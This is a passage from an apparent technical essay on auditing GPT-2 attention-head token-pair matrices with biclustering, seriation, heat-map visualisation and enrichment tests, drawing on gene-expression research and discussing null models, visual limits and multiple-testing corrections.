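Shabalin and colleagues tested LAS on the activity of 13,666 genes in 117 breast cancer samples. It took 85 minutes to produce 60 blocks, which ranged from 8 genes by 8 samples to 1,991 genes by 55 samples. The best block scored 12,883, compared with 6,316 for the best of more than 100,000 candidate blocks produced by clustering the rows and columns separately. One LAS block contained 27 of the 32 samples of a subtype called basal-like and no other samples.

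These are good results, but a block's high average doesn't mean that every row in the block raises every column, because the cells inside the LAS blocks varied about twice as much as those in the table as a whole (a variance of 1.96 against 1.00). The blocks also left most of the table's variation unexplained, since each typically accounted for less than a thousandth of the total.

The evidence on repeatability is also incomplete. Ten runs with different random starts gave very similar summary figures, such as the average block size and the amount of overlap. Shabalin and colleagues compared these figures but not the blocks themselves, so two reviewers might get the same statistics from different sets of tokens.

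### Searching without writing the matrix out

LAS needs only sums of rows and columns, which makes it well suited to low-rank matrices. If a stands for an attended token's 64 numbers in a GPT-2 head and b for an output token's, the sum of a row over several columns is

a·b₁ + a·b₂ + … = a·(b₁ + b₂ + …)

so one can add up the output vectors first and multiply only once per row. With 500 columns, summing the cells directly means adding 25 million entries. The shortcut takes 32,000 additions followed by about 3.2 million multiplications, and nobody has to store the 2.5 billion cells. A thousand searches of ten rounds each would take about 64 billion multiplications, which is seconds of work for a modern graphics processor.

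The other steps mostly fit this form too. Subtracting a block's average adds one column to each thin matrix, so after 60 blocks each has 124 columns instead of 64. Subtracting the average output vector from all the output vectors centres every row of the OV matrix.

Gene-expression tables contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would, and a few such values can produce tiny blocks with very high scores. Shabalin and colleagues therefore replaced each value x with log(1 + |x|), keeping its original sign. The language-model matrix no longer has low rank after this transformation, so a reviewer who wants the same protection can't use the low-rank shortcut and has to compute all 2.5 billion cells, at least in batches.

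### How strong must a block be?

Sun and Nobel give a formula for how many k × k blocks with an average of at least τ one should expect in an n × n table of independent noise:

expected number = C(n,k)² × Φ(−τk)

Setting this to one gives the strength that chance alone should produce about once. For a matrix the size of GPT-2's, the results are:

| Size of block | Average, in standard deviations |
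|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 6.15 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.91 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.54 |
| 500 × 500 | 0.21 |

Among 2.5 billion cells of noise, two or three should be at least six standard deviations above the mean, so one such cell is not extraordinary. Larger blocks can stand out from noise with a lower average, because noise averages out over many cells. But this threshold falls less than it would for a block chosen in advance, because the search chooses among about 10⁸¹ different 10 × 10 blocks.

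A more sophisticated method could not reliably detect much weaker blocks. *Detection of a sparse submatrix of a high-dimensional noisy matrix* (Butucea and Ingster, 2013) derives the strength below which no test, however long it runs, can reliably tell a block from independent noise. The formula describes the limit for very large matrices. For a 100 × 100 block in a matrix of this size, it gives about 0.50, close to the 0.54 in the table.

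Biclustering is weakest at finding a single harmful row, which may be what safety reviewers care about most. If one attended token promotes ten dangerous outputs, the block is 1 × 10, and its average must reach about 4.5 standard deviations to stand out from chance. A hundred tokens that share a mild, harmless tendency are much easier to detect.

### A head that has learned nothing

All these thresholds assume that the cells are independent. The cells of a token-pair matrix are dependent, so the LAS score is useless as a test of whether a head has learned anything.

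A random matrix can have the same size and rank as a GPT-2 head's OV matrix but contain no information about language. We can make one by filling two 50,257 × 64 matrices with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplying one by the transpose of the other. Dividing the product by 8 gives its cells a standard deviation of 1 as well.

Any one of the 64 columns, or directions, can be used to build a block from the 1% of attended tokens with the highest numbers in that column, about 500 tokens, and the 1% of output tokens chosen the same way. The top 1% of a standard normal distribution averages 2.67, so the chosen direction contributes an average of 2.67 × 2.67 / 8 = 0.89 to the block's entries. The other 63 directions contribute almost nothing to the average, because the tokens' numbers in them are random and cancel out. The block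 therefore averages about 0.89 standard deviations, more than four times the threshold of 0.21.

The block's LAS score is about 93,000, compared with 12,883 for the best block in the breast cancer data. A larger block would score higher. Along a single direction, the score peaks when the block covers about 27% of the rows and 27% of the columns. That block has about 13,600 tokens on each side and scores more than 3 million, even though it averages only 0.19.

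LAS would find such blocks quickly. It starts with 500 random columns, adds up their vectors, and keeps the rows that lie furthest along the direction of the sum. Then it keeps the columns that lie furthest along nearly the same direction. After one round, the block's average is already close to 0.9. Random factors have no preferred direction, so a different start is likely to give a different block of about the same strength. Even for a head that had learned nothing, the reviewer would get a long list of blocks, all with extremely small probabilities.

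LAS is not the only method with this problem. *A Goodness-of-fit Test on the Number of Biclusters* (Watanabe and Suzuki, 2021) presents a test for how many blocks a matrix contains, which tries zero blocks, then one, then two, and stops when what remains is consistent with noise. The test allows quite irregular arrangements of blocks, but it still assumes that the cells within each block are independent. It compares the largest singular value of what remains with the largest expected from independent noise. At GPT-2's vocabulary size, that noise would have a largest singular value of about 450. The random low-rank matrix has one above 6,000, so the test would reject "no blocks" even though nobody planted any.

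In a real model, even a head with random weights might produce blocks that look meaningful, because the embedding and unembedding are trained. If related tokens have similar vectors there, the blocks could group related tokens, such as one in which French cities promote the names of foods. A reviewer could easily mistake structure in the embeddings for something the head learned. A fair null model would have to keep both the low rank and the trained embeddings.

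### How the algorithms compare

Biologists have proposed dozens of biclustering algorithms, and which one you choose makes a large difference. In *A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques* (2017), Padilha and Campello tested 17 of them, including LAS, on 4,080 synthetic and 62 real datasets. They had planted the blocks in the synthetic data, so they knew where those blocks were.

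Padilha and Campello started with tables of 500 rows and 200 columns, each with a single 50 × 50 block. The blocks followed six patterns. In an "upregulated" block, for instance, every cell was 5, while the cells around it were normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a "shift" block, the rows rose and fell together but at different levels. Most algorithms, including LAS, could recover only the upregulated pattern. The most versatile was CPB, which groups rows by their correlation and recovered four of the six. They used separate data to test two algorithms that divide the whole table into a checkerboard.

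They then gave each algorithm only the patterns it had been able to recover, and made the task harder in five ways. They scored the answers with two measures, Clustering Error and the Campello Soft Index. Both compare the reported blocks with the true ones and penalise an algorithm for reporting the same block twice. An earlier study listed eight properties that a good measure should have. Each of these two measures has seven, and together they cover all eight, while the measures in previous comparisons had at most one.

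| What they varied | Algorithms that did well throughout |
|---|---|
| Amount of noise | COALESCE, FABIA, ISA, LAS, Plaid, SAMBA |
| Number of blocks, from 1 to 5 | BiBit, Bimax, COALESCE, CPB, FABIA, ISA, LAS, SAMBA, xMOTIFs |
| Overlap, equal in rows and columns | BiBit, Bimax, CPB |
| Overlap, unequal in rows and columns | BiBit, Bimax, SAMBA |
| Size of the block | BiBit, Bimax, COALESCE, LAS, Plaid, QUBIC, SAMBA |

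No algorithm did well in all five conditions. Overlap between blocks caused the most trouble, which matters for tokens with several meanings or uses. LAS handled noise, more blocks and different block sizes, but not overlap. COALESCE tended to report two overlapping blocks as one large block.

The success of BiBit and Bimax with overlap is less impressive than it looks. Both require a minimum number of rows and columns, and Padilha and Campello supplied the true size of the planted blocks. They also gave the true number of blocks to every algorithm that needs it. Someone reviewing an attention head wouldn't know the size or number of blocks. The upregulated blocks were also very easy to find. They averaged 5, while by the LAS score, chance would produce a 50 × 50 block averaging about 0.46 in a table of this size.

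The real data had no known blocks to recover, so on 27 gene-expression datasets Padilha and Campello checked whether the genes in each block shared a known biological function more often than chance would explain. All 146 of Plaid's blocks passed one version of this check, compared with 101 of the 197 from LAS, but Plaid found no blocks in two datasets. LAS was among the top three when they compared how strongly the blocks were associated with biological functions. On 35 cancer datasets, the two checkerboard algorithms did best at sorting samples into known types. They assign every sample to a group, while most of the others leave some out. Padilha and Campello conclude that the choice of algorithm depends on the task and on the patterns one hopes to find. That is reasonable advice for a biologist, but hard to follow when the purpose of the review is to learn which patterns exist.

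Later benchmarks are less encouraging about large tables. In *Comparison of sparse biclustering algorithms for gene expression datasets*, Nicholls and Wallace (2021) criticised the earlier practice of planting only one to five blocks. Most of their simulated datasets contained 20 blocks, and the largest contained 400 in a table of 6,000 samples and 10,000 genes. All the algorithms generally struggled when there were many genes or many blocks. Bayesian methods that adapt to both small and large blocks were the most accurate, but they were much slower. The comparison did not include LAS. Even the largest table had only 60 million cells, about a fortieth as many as one GPT-2 matrix.

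In *A survey of biclustering and clustering methods*, Lan, Tang and Liu (2025) compared five biclustering and 21 clustering methods on ten datasets of gene activity in single cells, the largest with about 408 million entries. They judged only how well each method grouped the biological cells, so their results give little evidence of whether the blocks were right. They recommend biclustering for finding local patterns or for exploring data that experts have already partly labelled, and ordinary clustering for unknown data. A newly trained attention head is closer to unknown data, although the tokens have readable names.

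Researchers still use LAS as a baseline. *HBIC* (2024) introduced an algorithm that beat it on 315 synthetic datasets, but those mixed different types of data, whereas a token-pair matrix contains only numbers. *G-bic* is more useful to auditors. It is a program that generates tables with planted blocks of many kinds, including overlapping ones. Planting blocks in a copy of a head's matrix would show which ones an algorithm can recover there. For real matrices, *NVE* (2026) proposes a measure of quality that does not require knowing the true blocks, which nobody does.

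### What a fast search misses

A table with m rows and n columns has 2^(m+n) possible submatrices, too many to check them all, so LAS improves a candidate block step by step and stops when changing only the rows or only the columns no longer improves it. It may therefore miss a much stronger block elsewhere in the table.

Gamarnik and Li (2016), in *Finding a Large Submatrix of a Gaussian Random Matrix*, calculated how far LAS falls short of the best block in pure noise. As an n × n matrix grows, the best k × k block has an average of about 2√(log n / k). A single run of LAS with a fixed block size reaches about √(2 log n / k), which is 71% of the best. They also describe a simple alternative that starts with one cell, alternately adds the best available row and column, and reaches 94%. They conjecture that no algorithm can find blocks above about 96% of the best in a reasonable time as the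 blocks grow with the matrix. They base the conjecture on a change in how the strongest blocks overlap, and have not proved it.

A reviewer who runs LAS and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the matrix contains no block. But the result concerns the strongest block that arises by chance in noise, and a block created by training may be much easier to find. Shabalin and colleagues tested this on 440 matrices of noise, each with one planted block. LAS failed to find the block in only three matrices with 1,000 starts, and in none with 10,000.

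They counted a search as successful, though, if it returned any block that scored at least as high as the planted one. This is a sensible test of whether the search finds high-scoring blocks, but a reviewer needs to know whether it finds a particular block. In a matrix with many strong blocks, LAS could pass the test every time and never return the weak block that matters. Subtracting each block before searching for the next helps only if the reviewer continues long enough to reach the weak one.

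### Blocks in neural networks

None of the studies above applied biclustering to a token-pair matrix, and the two below used it to look for groups of neurons in neural networks. So the case for using it on attention heads rests on its record with gene-expression data and on the arithmetic of low-rank matrices.

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) used biclustering to make a diagram readable. Its tool, CNNVis, displays image-classifying networks, which can have millions of connections between neurons. CNNVis first groups neurons that respond to similar classes of images. For each pair of groups in neighbouring layers, it averages the positive and negative connections separately, because a single average could hide strong connections that cancel out. It then takes the strongest remaining connection and all others of similar strength,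 finds sets of groups in which these connections link every group in one layer to every group in the next, and draws each set's connections as one bundle. It repeats this until the remaining connections are weaker than a threshold.

The user sets this threshold and the meaning of "similar strength", and can move neurons between groups. By default, the diagram leaves out weak connections. This is convenient for experts exploring a network they are trying to improve. An audit would have to record the settings, since another reviewer could get different bundles from the same network with different settings. The procedure also doesn't compare its results with chance.

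Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They divided all the neurons in a network into 12 groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups, rather than looking for biclusters. Their measure, the normalised cut, adds up the share of each group's connection strength that leads outside the group. A low total means the network divides well. They shuffled the weights within each layer at least 50 times and measured the shuffled networks the same way.

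Six large networks trained to classify photographs each divided more cleanly than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. The results for smaller networks were mixed and depended on what Filan and colleagues compared them with. One common penalty on large weights made small image networks easier to divide, but no easier relative to their shuffled versions. The penalty had changed the distribution of the weights, and that change alone made the networks easier to divide. Comparing them only with untrained networks would have made it look as if training had organised the neurons into groups.

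Shuffling is a reasonable baseline there because each weight is a separate number that training can adjust. Shuffling the cells of a token-pair matrix would destroy its low rank and leave something very close to independent noise. The random head described earlier would then have far stronger blocks than any of its shuffled versions, even though it has learned nothing. To use this approach on an attention head, a reviewer would have to randomise the weights that produce the matrix and then recompute the cells.

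## What does reordering the rows and columns reveal, and what disappears on the screen?

Seriation reorders a table's rows and columns so that similar ones are next to each other. It keeps every cell, whereas biclustering returns only a list of blocks. A reviewer can then look at the whole table as a picture, with colours in place of numbers. A token-pair matrix needs this kind of reordering because a token's number in the vocabulary has little to do with its meaning.

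### A small table before and after

Here is the made-up head for countries and capitals with its tokens in alphabetical order:

| Attended token | France | in | Japan | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 0 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

It takes some effort to see which tokens belong together. The next table contains the same 25 numbers:

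| Attended token | Paris | France | in | Japan | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

After reordering, the French and Japanese names occupy opposite corners. The negative numbers in the other two corners show that "France" suppresses Japanese names and "Japan" suppresses French ones. The rows and columns are in different orders, which is allowed because a token can behave differently as an attended token and as an output.

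To find such an order, a computer needs a criterion for comparing one order with another. *Exact Matrix Seriation through Mathematical Optimization* (Blanco, Marín and Puerto, 2025) uses two criteria that compare each cell with its neighbours. The measure of effectiveness is the sum of the products of all pairs of adjacent cells, so it is high when large values sit together. Von Neumann stress is the sum of the squared differences between adjacent cells, so lower is better. When each pair is counted once, the new order raises the measure of effectiveness from −29 to 44 and cuts the stress from 238 to 54, and no other order does better on either criterion.

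Five rows can be ordered in 120 ways, but 20 rows can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Blanco and colleagues avoided trying every order by treating each row as a city and the difference between two rows as a distance, then finding the shortest route through all the cities. With a one-hour limit per table, they found the best order under both criteria for every table of 30 to 100 rows that they tried. Under Moore stress, a criterion that also compares diagonal neighbours, they did so for fewer than 10% of these tables. For much larger tables, researchers rely on approximate methods.

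### The clustered heat map

Since the late 1990s, biologists have often displayed gene-expression tables as clustered heat maps, in which a tree determines the order of the genes:

1. Calculate how similar each pair of genes is, for example by correlation.
2. Merge the two most similar genes into a cluster.
3. Treat that cluster as a single item and merge the next most similar pair.
4. Repeat until one cluster contains everything. The merges form a tree with one gene at the end of each branch.
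5. Draw the rows in the order of the branch ends, with one colour for high activity and another for low.

The tree only partly determines the order, because the two branches at any merge can swap places. A tree with n genes therefore allows 2ⁿ⁻¹ orders. Bar-Joseph, Gifford and Jaakkola (2001) point out in *Fast optimal leaf ordering for hierarchical clustering* that biologists often assume genes next to each other in the picture are related, so the choice of order affects their conclusions.

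Optimal leaf ordering picks the order with the highest total similarity between neighbours. The algorithm starts with the smallest branches and, for each branch, records the best total for every possible pair of genes at the two ends. When two branches meet, it tries every pair of genes that could sit side by side at the join and keeps the best. Bar-Joseph and colleagues applied it to 800 genes that become active at different stages of the cell cycle, and found that it put the groups in the correct order in time.

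The result still depends on the tree, and *K-ary clustering with optimal leaf ordering for gene expression data* (2003) describes this kind of clustering as very sensitive to noise. A small change in the data can change an early merge, and optimal leaf ordering can't undo that merge.

### Which methods can handle 50,000 tokens?

Optimal leaf ordering took seven minutes to order 1,500 rows of random numbers on an ordinary 2001 computer. In the worst case, its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of rows, so GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would take about 17 years on the same machine. Ordering 3,684 genes took only about four minutes, but at the same rate of growth, GPT-2's vocabulary would still take about 100 days. Computers are much faster now, but GPT-2 has 288 token-pair matrices, and each needs one order for its rows and another for its columns.

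Spectral ordering is more practical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MHeatmap*, describe a version that orders rows and columns together. It gives each row i a position xᵢ on a line and each column j a position yⱼ, and minimises

Σ Bᵢⱼ (xᵢ − yⱼ)²

where Bᵢⱼ is the number in the cell. A large number pulls its row and column towards each other. To stop everything from collapsing onto one point, the positions must add up to zero and their squares must add up to one. The solution is an eigenvector called the Fiedler vector, and sorting the positions gives the two orders. Wang and colleagues also add terms that pull together rows with similar columns, and columns with similar rows.

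The computer can find this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying the table by a list of numbers, without building a second table of similarities between rows. For a GPT-2 head, the matrix's low rank cuts each multiplication from 2.5 billion steps to 6.4 million. But the method doesn't allow negative entries, and token-pair matrices have many. Setting them to zero would destroy the low rank. The largest table Wang and colleagues tested had 2,143 rows and 868 columns.

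The simplest method that works with negative numbers is to sort the tokens by their weights in the leading singular vectors. In the five-token example, sorting by the weights in piece 1 gives the order in the second table above. In a real head, this order uses only one of the 64 pieces, so tokens that differ only in the other 63 can end up next to each other.

A reviewer who wants to use optimal leaf ordering can group the tokens first. A fast clustering method could divide the vocabulary into 2,000 groups of about 25 tokens, and ordering the 2,000 averaged rows takes minutes. Each cell of the smaller table is then an average of about 630 original cells. Shrinking the full matrix to fit a screen also averages many cells into each pixel.

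### What one pixel can show

A picture of 2,000 × 2,000 pixels has 4 million pixels for 2.5 billion entries, so each pixel represents about 630 of them. Suppose each pixel shows the average of its entries, and the entries are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The averages then have a standard deviation of 1/√630, or about 0.04. An entry 10 standard deviations above the mean would raise its pixel by about 10/630, or 0.016, which is less than half the ordinary variation between pixels, so nobody could see it. The brightest of 4 million noise pixels should reach about 0.2, and a single entry would need to be about 125 standard deviations above the mean to raise its pixel by that much.

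Averaging works much better for broad patterns, provided the order places related rows and columns together. For example, a block of 100 × 100 tokens might have every cell raised by 0.6 standard deviations. If its rows and columns are adjacent, the block covers about 4 × 4 pixels, and each pixel is above the mean by 15 times the typical noise in a pixel. If the order scatters them, the block becomes invisible because most of the affected pixels contain only one raised cell and change by about 0.001 standard deviations.

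Each pixel could instead show its largest entry. A pixel of pure noise would typically show about 3.1, and the brightest noise pixel about 6, so the lone entry of 10 would stand out. But the block would almost disappear, because its pixels would rise only from about 3.1 to 3.7, while noise alone varies by about 0.36. Seeing the tokens that a head strongly suppresses would require a second picture, showing the smallest entries. A viewer also couldn't tell whether a bright pixel contains one large entry or 600. If one entry in every thousand were as high as 10, about 47% of the pixels would contain at least one and look bright.

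None of these pictures has room for the tokens' names. A readable label needs about 10 pixels of height, so a screen can show about 200 labelled rows and 200 labelled columns, and one GPT-2 matrix would fill 63,000 screens. *ReorderBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tests reordering methods, stops at 400 × 400 cells because at that size each cell is only two pixels wide on a common display.

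### How genome researchers browse larger maps

Genome researchers work with even larger tables called contact maps, which record how often any two stretches of DNA lie close together in the cell nucleus. A contact map can have 3 million rows and 3 million columns, about 3,600 times as many cells as a GPT-2 matrix. According to *Hi-C analysis*, researchers discovered two major features of genome folding, compartments and domains, by looking at such maps.

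*HiGlass* (Kerpedjiev, Abdennur and colleagues, 2018) presents a browser that works like an online street map. It stores the contact map at many resolutions, each half as fine as the last, and sums neighbouring cells to make the coarser versions. It loads only the tiles of 256 × 256 cells that the user is looking at. Eight halvings would shrink a GPT-2 matrix to a single tile. Newer databases such as *Pig Matrix* still have browsers built on HiGlass.

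Kerpedjiev and colleagues used HiGlass to compare liver cells from normal mice with cells that lacked a gene involved in folding DNA. They noticed small dark patches that they had not been looking for, zoomed in, and found that the patches tended to line up with long, active genes. They also displayed the results of seven programs that mark domains on the same map, and few regions had been marked by more than one program. Their other evidence concerns speed. The server answered 97% of 2.8 million requests within half a second. In an earlier experiment, users made fewer observations when the delay was longer than that. Response times don't measure how many patterns a user would miss.

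Zooming helps only if something in the coarse view suggests where to zoom. This problem also affects labels in HiGlass. When space is short, HiGlass keeps the names of widely cited genes and shows those of obscure genes only close up. A similar rule for tokens would hide the rare ones first, including some glitch tokens that a reviewer may be looking for.

Summing neighbouring cells works better for contact maps than for token-pair matrices. The rows of a contact map follow the order of the DNA, so neighbouring cells usually belong together, and the counts are never negative, so they can't cancel out. The coarse view of a token-pair matrix depends on how well seriation ordered the tokens, and a strong promotion can cancel a strong suppression in the same pixel.

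*HiPiler* (Lekschas, Bach and colleagues, 2018) takes a different approach because zooming out loses fine patterns. Other programs pick out regions of interest, and HiPiler cuts these from the map and shows them as small pictures, called snippets, which the user can sort, filter and stack into piles. The top of a pile shows either the average of its snippets or how much they vary, so an unusual snippet is less likely to disappear into the average. HiPiler can handle up to 2,000 snippets. *A Generic Framework and Library for Exploration of Small Multiples* (Lekschas, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) later turned piling into a general software library.

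Before building HiPiler, Lekschas and colleagues interviewed ten experts. Five experts, three of them from the interviews, later used the tool for one to two hours each, mostly on their own data. All five learned it quickly and found it useful. One traced a set of noisy snippets to a part of the map where the data were poor. The experts divided their time equally between the snippets and the full map because they often needed to see a snippet's surroundings. The sessions had no comparison group and no known answers to check against, so they show that experts like the tool but not that they reach correct conclusions with it.

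For an attention head, the snippets could be blocks that a biclustering algorithm found, each small enough to label. The reviewer would then depend on that algorithm to find the patterns. In one of Lekschas and colleagues' examples, the full map contained patterns that the program had missed.

### How well do computed orders work?

Zhu and colleagues generated 8.5 million matrices with known patterns, scrambled the rows and columns of most of them, and tested 45 existing reordering methods on a fifth of the collection. They scored each result by dividing the quality of the pattern after reordering by its quality in the correct order. The table shows average scores for matrices with continuous values. A star is one row and one column full of large entries, and a band is a stripe parallel to the diagonal.

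| Method | Blocks on the diagonal | Blocks off the diagonal | Stars | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal leaf ordering | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Leading principal component | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Spectral ordering | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Neural network by Zhu and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Sorting by the leading principal component is much like sorting by the leading singular vector. The two methods easiest to run on 50,000 rows are therefore much worse at recovering blocks than optimal leaf ordering. All the existing methods do badly on stars, the pattern most like a single token with many strong effects. The neural network does much better, but Zhu and colleagues trained it on the same kinds of matrices they tested it on, with a separate set of models for each matrix size. The generated matrices are also all symmetric, unlike an OV matrix.

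Wang and colleagues reached almost the opposite ranking on 300 artificial tables with different numbers of rows and columns. Optimal leaf ordering did far worse than their spectral method, even on clean blocks. It placed 24% of the table's total near the diagonal, compared with 90% for theirs. This is probably because they measured how close the large entries came to the diagonal, while optimal leaf ordering arranges rows and columns separately. It can gather a block perfectly and still place it far from the diagonal, where a person would see it just as easily.

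To check their scores against human judgement, Zhu and colleagues asked three experts which of two versions of a matrix showed a clearer pattern. The experts agreed well, with a reliability of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. But they had first discussed what a good pattern looks like, so people without that preparation might agree less.

*Improved Visual Saliency of Graph Clusters with Orderable Node-Link Layouts* (Al-Naami, Médoc and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordering the points in a network helps people find groups. In the study, 139 people counted the clusters in networks of 50, 100 or 300 points. The networks were drawn as diagrams rather than matrices, with the points along a line or circle and curves or straight lines joining the connected ones, so the order mattered much as it does in a matrix. When the points were in their true order, the median accuracy was 100%, even for clusters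 that were loose or poorly separated. With optimal leaf ordering or another computed order, it fell to between 75% and 85% for those clusters. Someone who counts four clusters when there are five scores 80%, so the typical error was about one cluster.

Al-Naami and colleagues also summarise three earlier experiments with reordered matrices. In two of them, people identified clusters better in matrices than in diagrams that place connected points close together. The third found no significant difference. The largest network tested had about 500 points, a hundredth of the size of GPT-2's vocabulary.

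Every picture in Al-Naami and colleagues' experiment contained between three and seven clusters, so the experiment did not measure how often people report clusters in a picture that has none.

### Different pictures of the same data

The order of the rows and columns can make one group look like several. Zhu and colleagues note that splitting the rows of one block into two separate runs turns it into four blocks, two on the diagonal and two off it.

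Two good criteria can also disagree. Suppose three rows are identical except for their strengths, which are 1, 2 and 3. Minimising stress favours the order 1, 2, 3, which has a stress of 1 + 1 = 2, over 1, 3, 2, which has a stress of 4 + 1 = 5. The result is a gradual slope. Maximising the measure of effectiveness favours 1, 3, 2, which scores 1 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 9, over 1, 2, 3, which scores 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. The result is a ridge in the middle. A viewer might therefore describe the same three rows as a gradual trend or a central group, depending on which criterion ordered them.

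Blanco and colleagues found that criteria for choosing an order can disagree widely on real data. For a table of Irish voters' answers to political questions, the order with the best measure of effectiveness had a von Neumann stress 50% above the lowest they found. For a table of animals and their characteristics, the best order for von Neumann stress was 60% worse on Moore stress, although the two criteria differ only in whether diagonal neighbours count. On a table of objects from Swiss graves, their search for the lowest Moore stress ran out of time and ended with an order 20% worse than one they had found while optimising another criterion.

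Any of these methods will also improve the score of a table that contains no structure. When Blanco and colleagues reordered 100 × 100 tables of random zeros and ones, the best order lowered von Neumann stress by 17% on average. The reduction was 29% in 10 × 10 tables. Bar-Joseph and colleagues applied optimal leaf ordering to random numbers, and the similarity between neighbours rose by about 20%. Improvements can be much larger in tables with real structure. Stress fell by 83% when Blanco and colleagues used the distances between 100 points on a plane. An improvement of 20% therefore means little unless the reviewer knows how much the same method improves suitable null data.

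The random low-rank head in the previous section could supply null data for a token-pair matrix. If a reviewer sorted the rows and columns of that head's matrix along one of its 64 directions, two opposite corners of the picture would be bright and the other two dark. The reviewer would need to see such pictures next to the real one, as in the lineups in the safeguards below, to know that bright corners are not evidence of learning.

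## What can enrichment tests show, and how do they mislead?

In an enrichment test, the reviewer chooses a set of tokens in advance, such as every token made up only of digits, and tests whether a feature or attention head promotes more members of the set than chance would explain. Biclustering and seriation instead produce groups of tokens that the reviewer must then name. Biologists use enrichment tests to interpret lists of genes. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026) reports that the topic appears in the titles or abstracts of about 10,000 articles a year. The tests suit audits because a second person can recompute the answer from the same set and weights.

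### Counting members in a short list

Suppose a reviewer lists the 100 tokens that a GPT-2 feature promotes most. Of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, 1,691 are all digits, so a random list of 100 should contain about 3.4 of them. This list contains 12. The hypergeometric test gives the probability that a random list would contain at least that many:

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(1691, i) × C(48566, 100 − i) / C(50257, 100), summed over i from 12 to 100

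The first factor is the number of ways to choose i digit tokens, and the second is the number of ways to fill the rest of the list with other tokens. The denominator is the number of possible lists. The answer, about 1.4 in 10,000, is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the list were chosen at random. Biologists call this kind of test over-representation analysis.

Very small sets give weak evidence even when the match is perfect. In the made-up head for countries and capitals, the two outputs that "France" promotes most are the two French names. But five tokens form only ten pairs, so a random pair would match the French names one time in ten.

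### Correcting for thousands of tests

A reviewer who tests 5,000 features against five sets runs 25,000 tests. If each test has a 1.4 in 10,000 chance of a false hit, the reviewer should expect three or four false hits. Testing the same five sets on every row of GPT-2's 144 OV matrices takes 36 million tests and should produce about 5,000 false hits.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5%, each of the 25,000 p-values would have to be below 2 in a million, and the list above would need 15 digit tokens instead of 12. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It allows some false hits but limits their expected share of all hits, here to 5%:

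1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position k a threshold of k × 0.05 / 25,000.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold.
4. Accept that result and every result before it.

The list with 12 digit tokens would pass only if about 70 of the 25,000 tests gave p-values at least as small as its own. Chance should account for about 5% of those 70, or three or four. This 5% limit is guaranteed for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent ones. The Benjamini-Yekutieli variant guarantees it for every kind of dependence, but with 25,000 tests its thresholds are about 11 times stricter.

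To measure the effect of correction, Bora and colleagues tested random lists of genes against the pathways in the Reactome database. Without correction, an average of 10.4 pathways per list had a p-value below 0.01. With the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the average fell to 0.02.

The correction should also cover tests that the analyst could have chosen to report. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examines four attention heads in Gemma 4 that matter for certain tasks. All four rank among the top 38 of 192 heads at copying text, and the hypergeometric test gives a probability of 0.0013. The researchers then shuffled the copying scores 10,000 times, each time picking the best of three measures and three cut-offs, and the probability rose to 0.013. A fifth important head ranked 114th. Counting it as a miss, without the allowance for choices, gives 0.006. The finding holds under either adjustment,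 but the first probability was too low by a factor of up to ten.

### Using the whole ranking

The choice of 100 tokens is arbitrary, and a short list can miss a weak effect on many tokens. GPT-2 has 2,775 tokens written entirely in capitals. If a feature raised each of their scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, its top 100 would contain about 7.5 of them instead of the 5.5 expected by chance. Even without any effect, the top 100 would contain eight or more about one time in five.

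Gene set enrichment analysis uses the full ranking instead. The analyst goes down the list from the most promoted item to the least, and keeps a running sum that rises at each member of the set and falls at every other item. In the simplest version, which *Computation of significance scores of unweighted Gene Set Enrichment Analyses* describes, the steps have fixed sizes:

running sum = (members so far) / m − (other items so far) / (N − m)

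Here m is the size of the set and N is the number of items. The enrichment score is the value of the sum where it is furthest from zero. *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* gives the more common weighted version, in which genes more strongly linked to the condition under study add larger steps.

For the "France" row of the made-up head, the sums are:

| Set | Paris | France | in | Japan | Tokyo |
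|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French names | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Capitals | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 | 0 |

The French names reach 1, the highest possible score. The capitals reach 0.5 in both directions, because "France" promotes one capital and suppresses the other. A reviewer who saw only a score of 0.5 would think the head mildly promotes capitals, so publishing the whole curve helps.

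If the tokens were independent, the running sum on the full vocabulary would detect the small rise in all-capital tokens with a p-value of about 1 in 2,000. Ranking also did better in a test on real gene data. In *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024) analysed gene-activity data from 37 lung cancer patients, then repeated the analysis with only five of them. The ranking method recovered 73% of the pathways it had found in the full data, compared with 42% for over-representation analysis.

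### Token sets in GPT-2

In 2024, interpretability researchers applied the running sum to tokens and called the method token set enrichment analysis. They took features from one layer of the smallest GPT-2 and ranked the vocabulary by how strongly each feature promotes each token. To reduce the work, they kept the 5,000 features with the most skewed scores, meaning those with a long tail of strongly promoted tokens. Their sets came from three sources:

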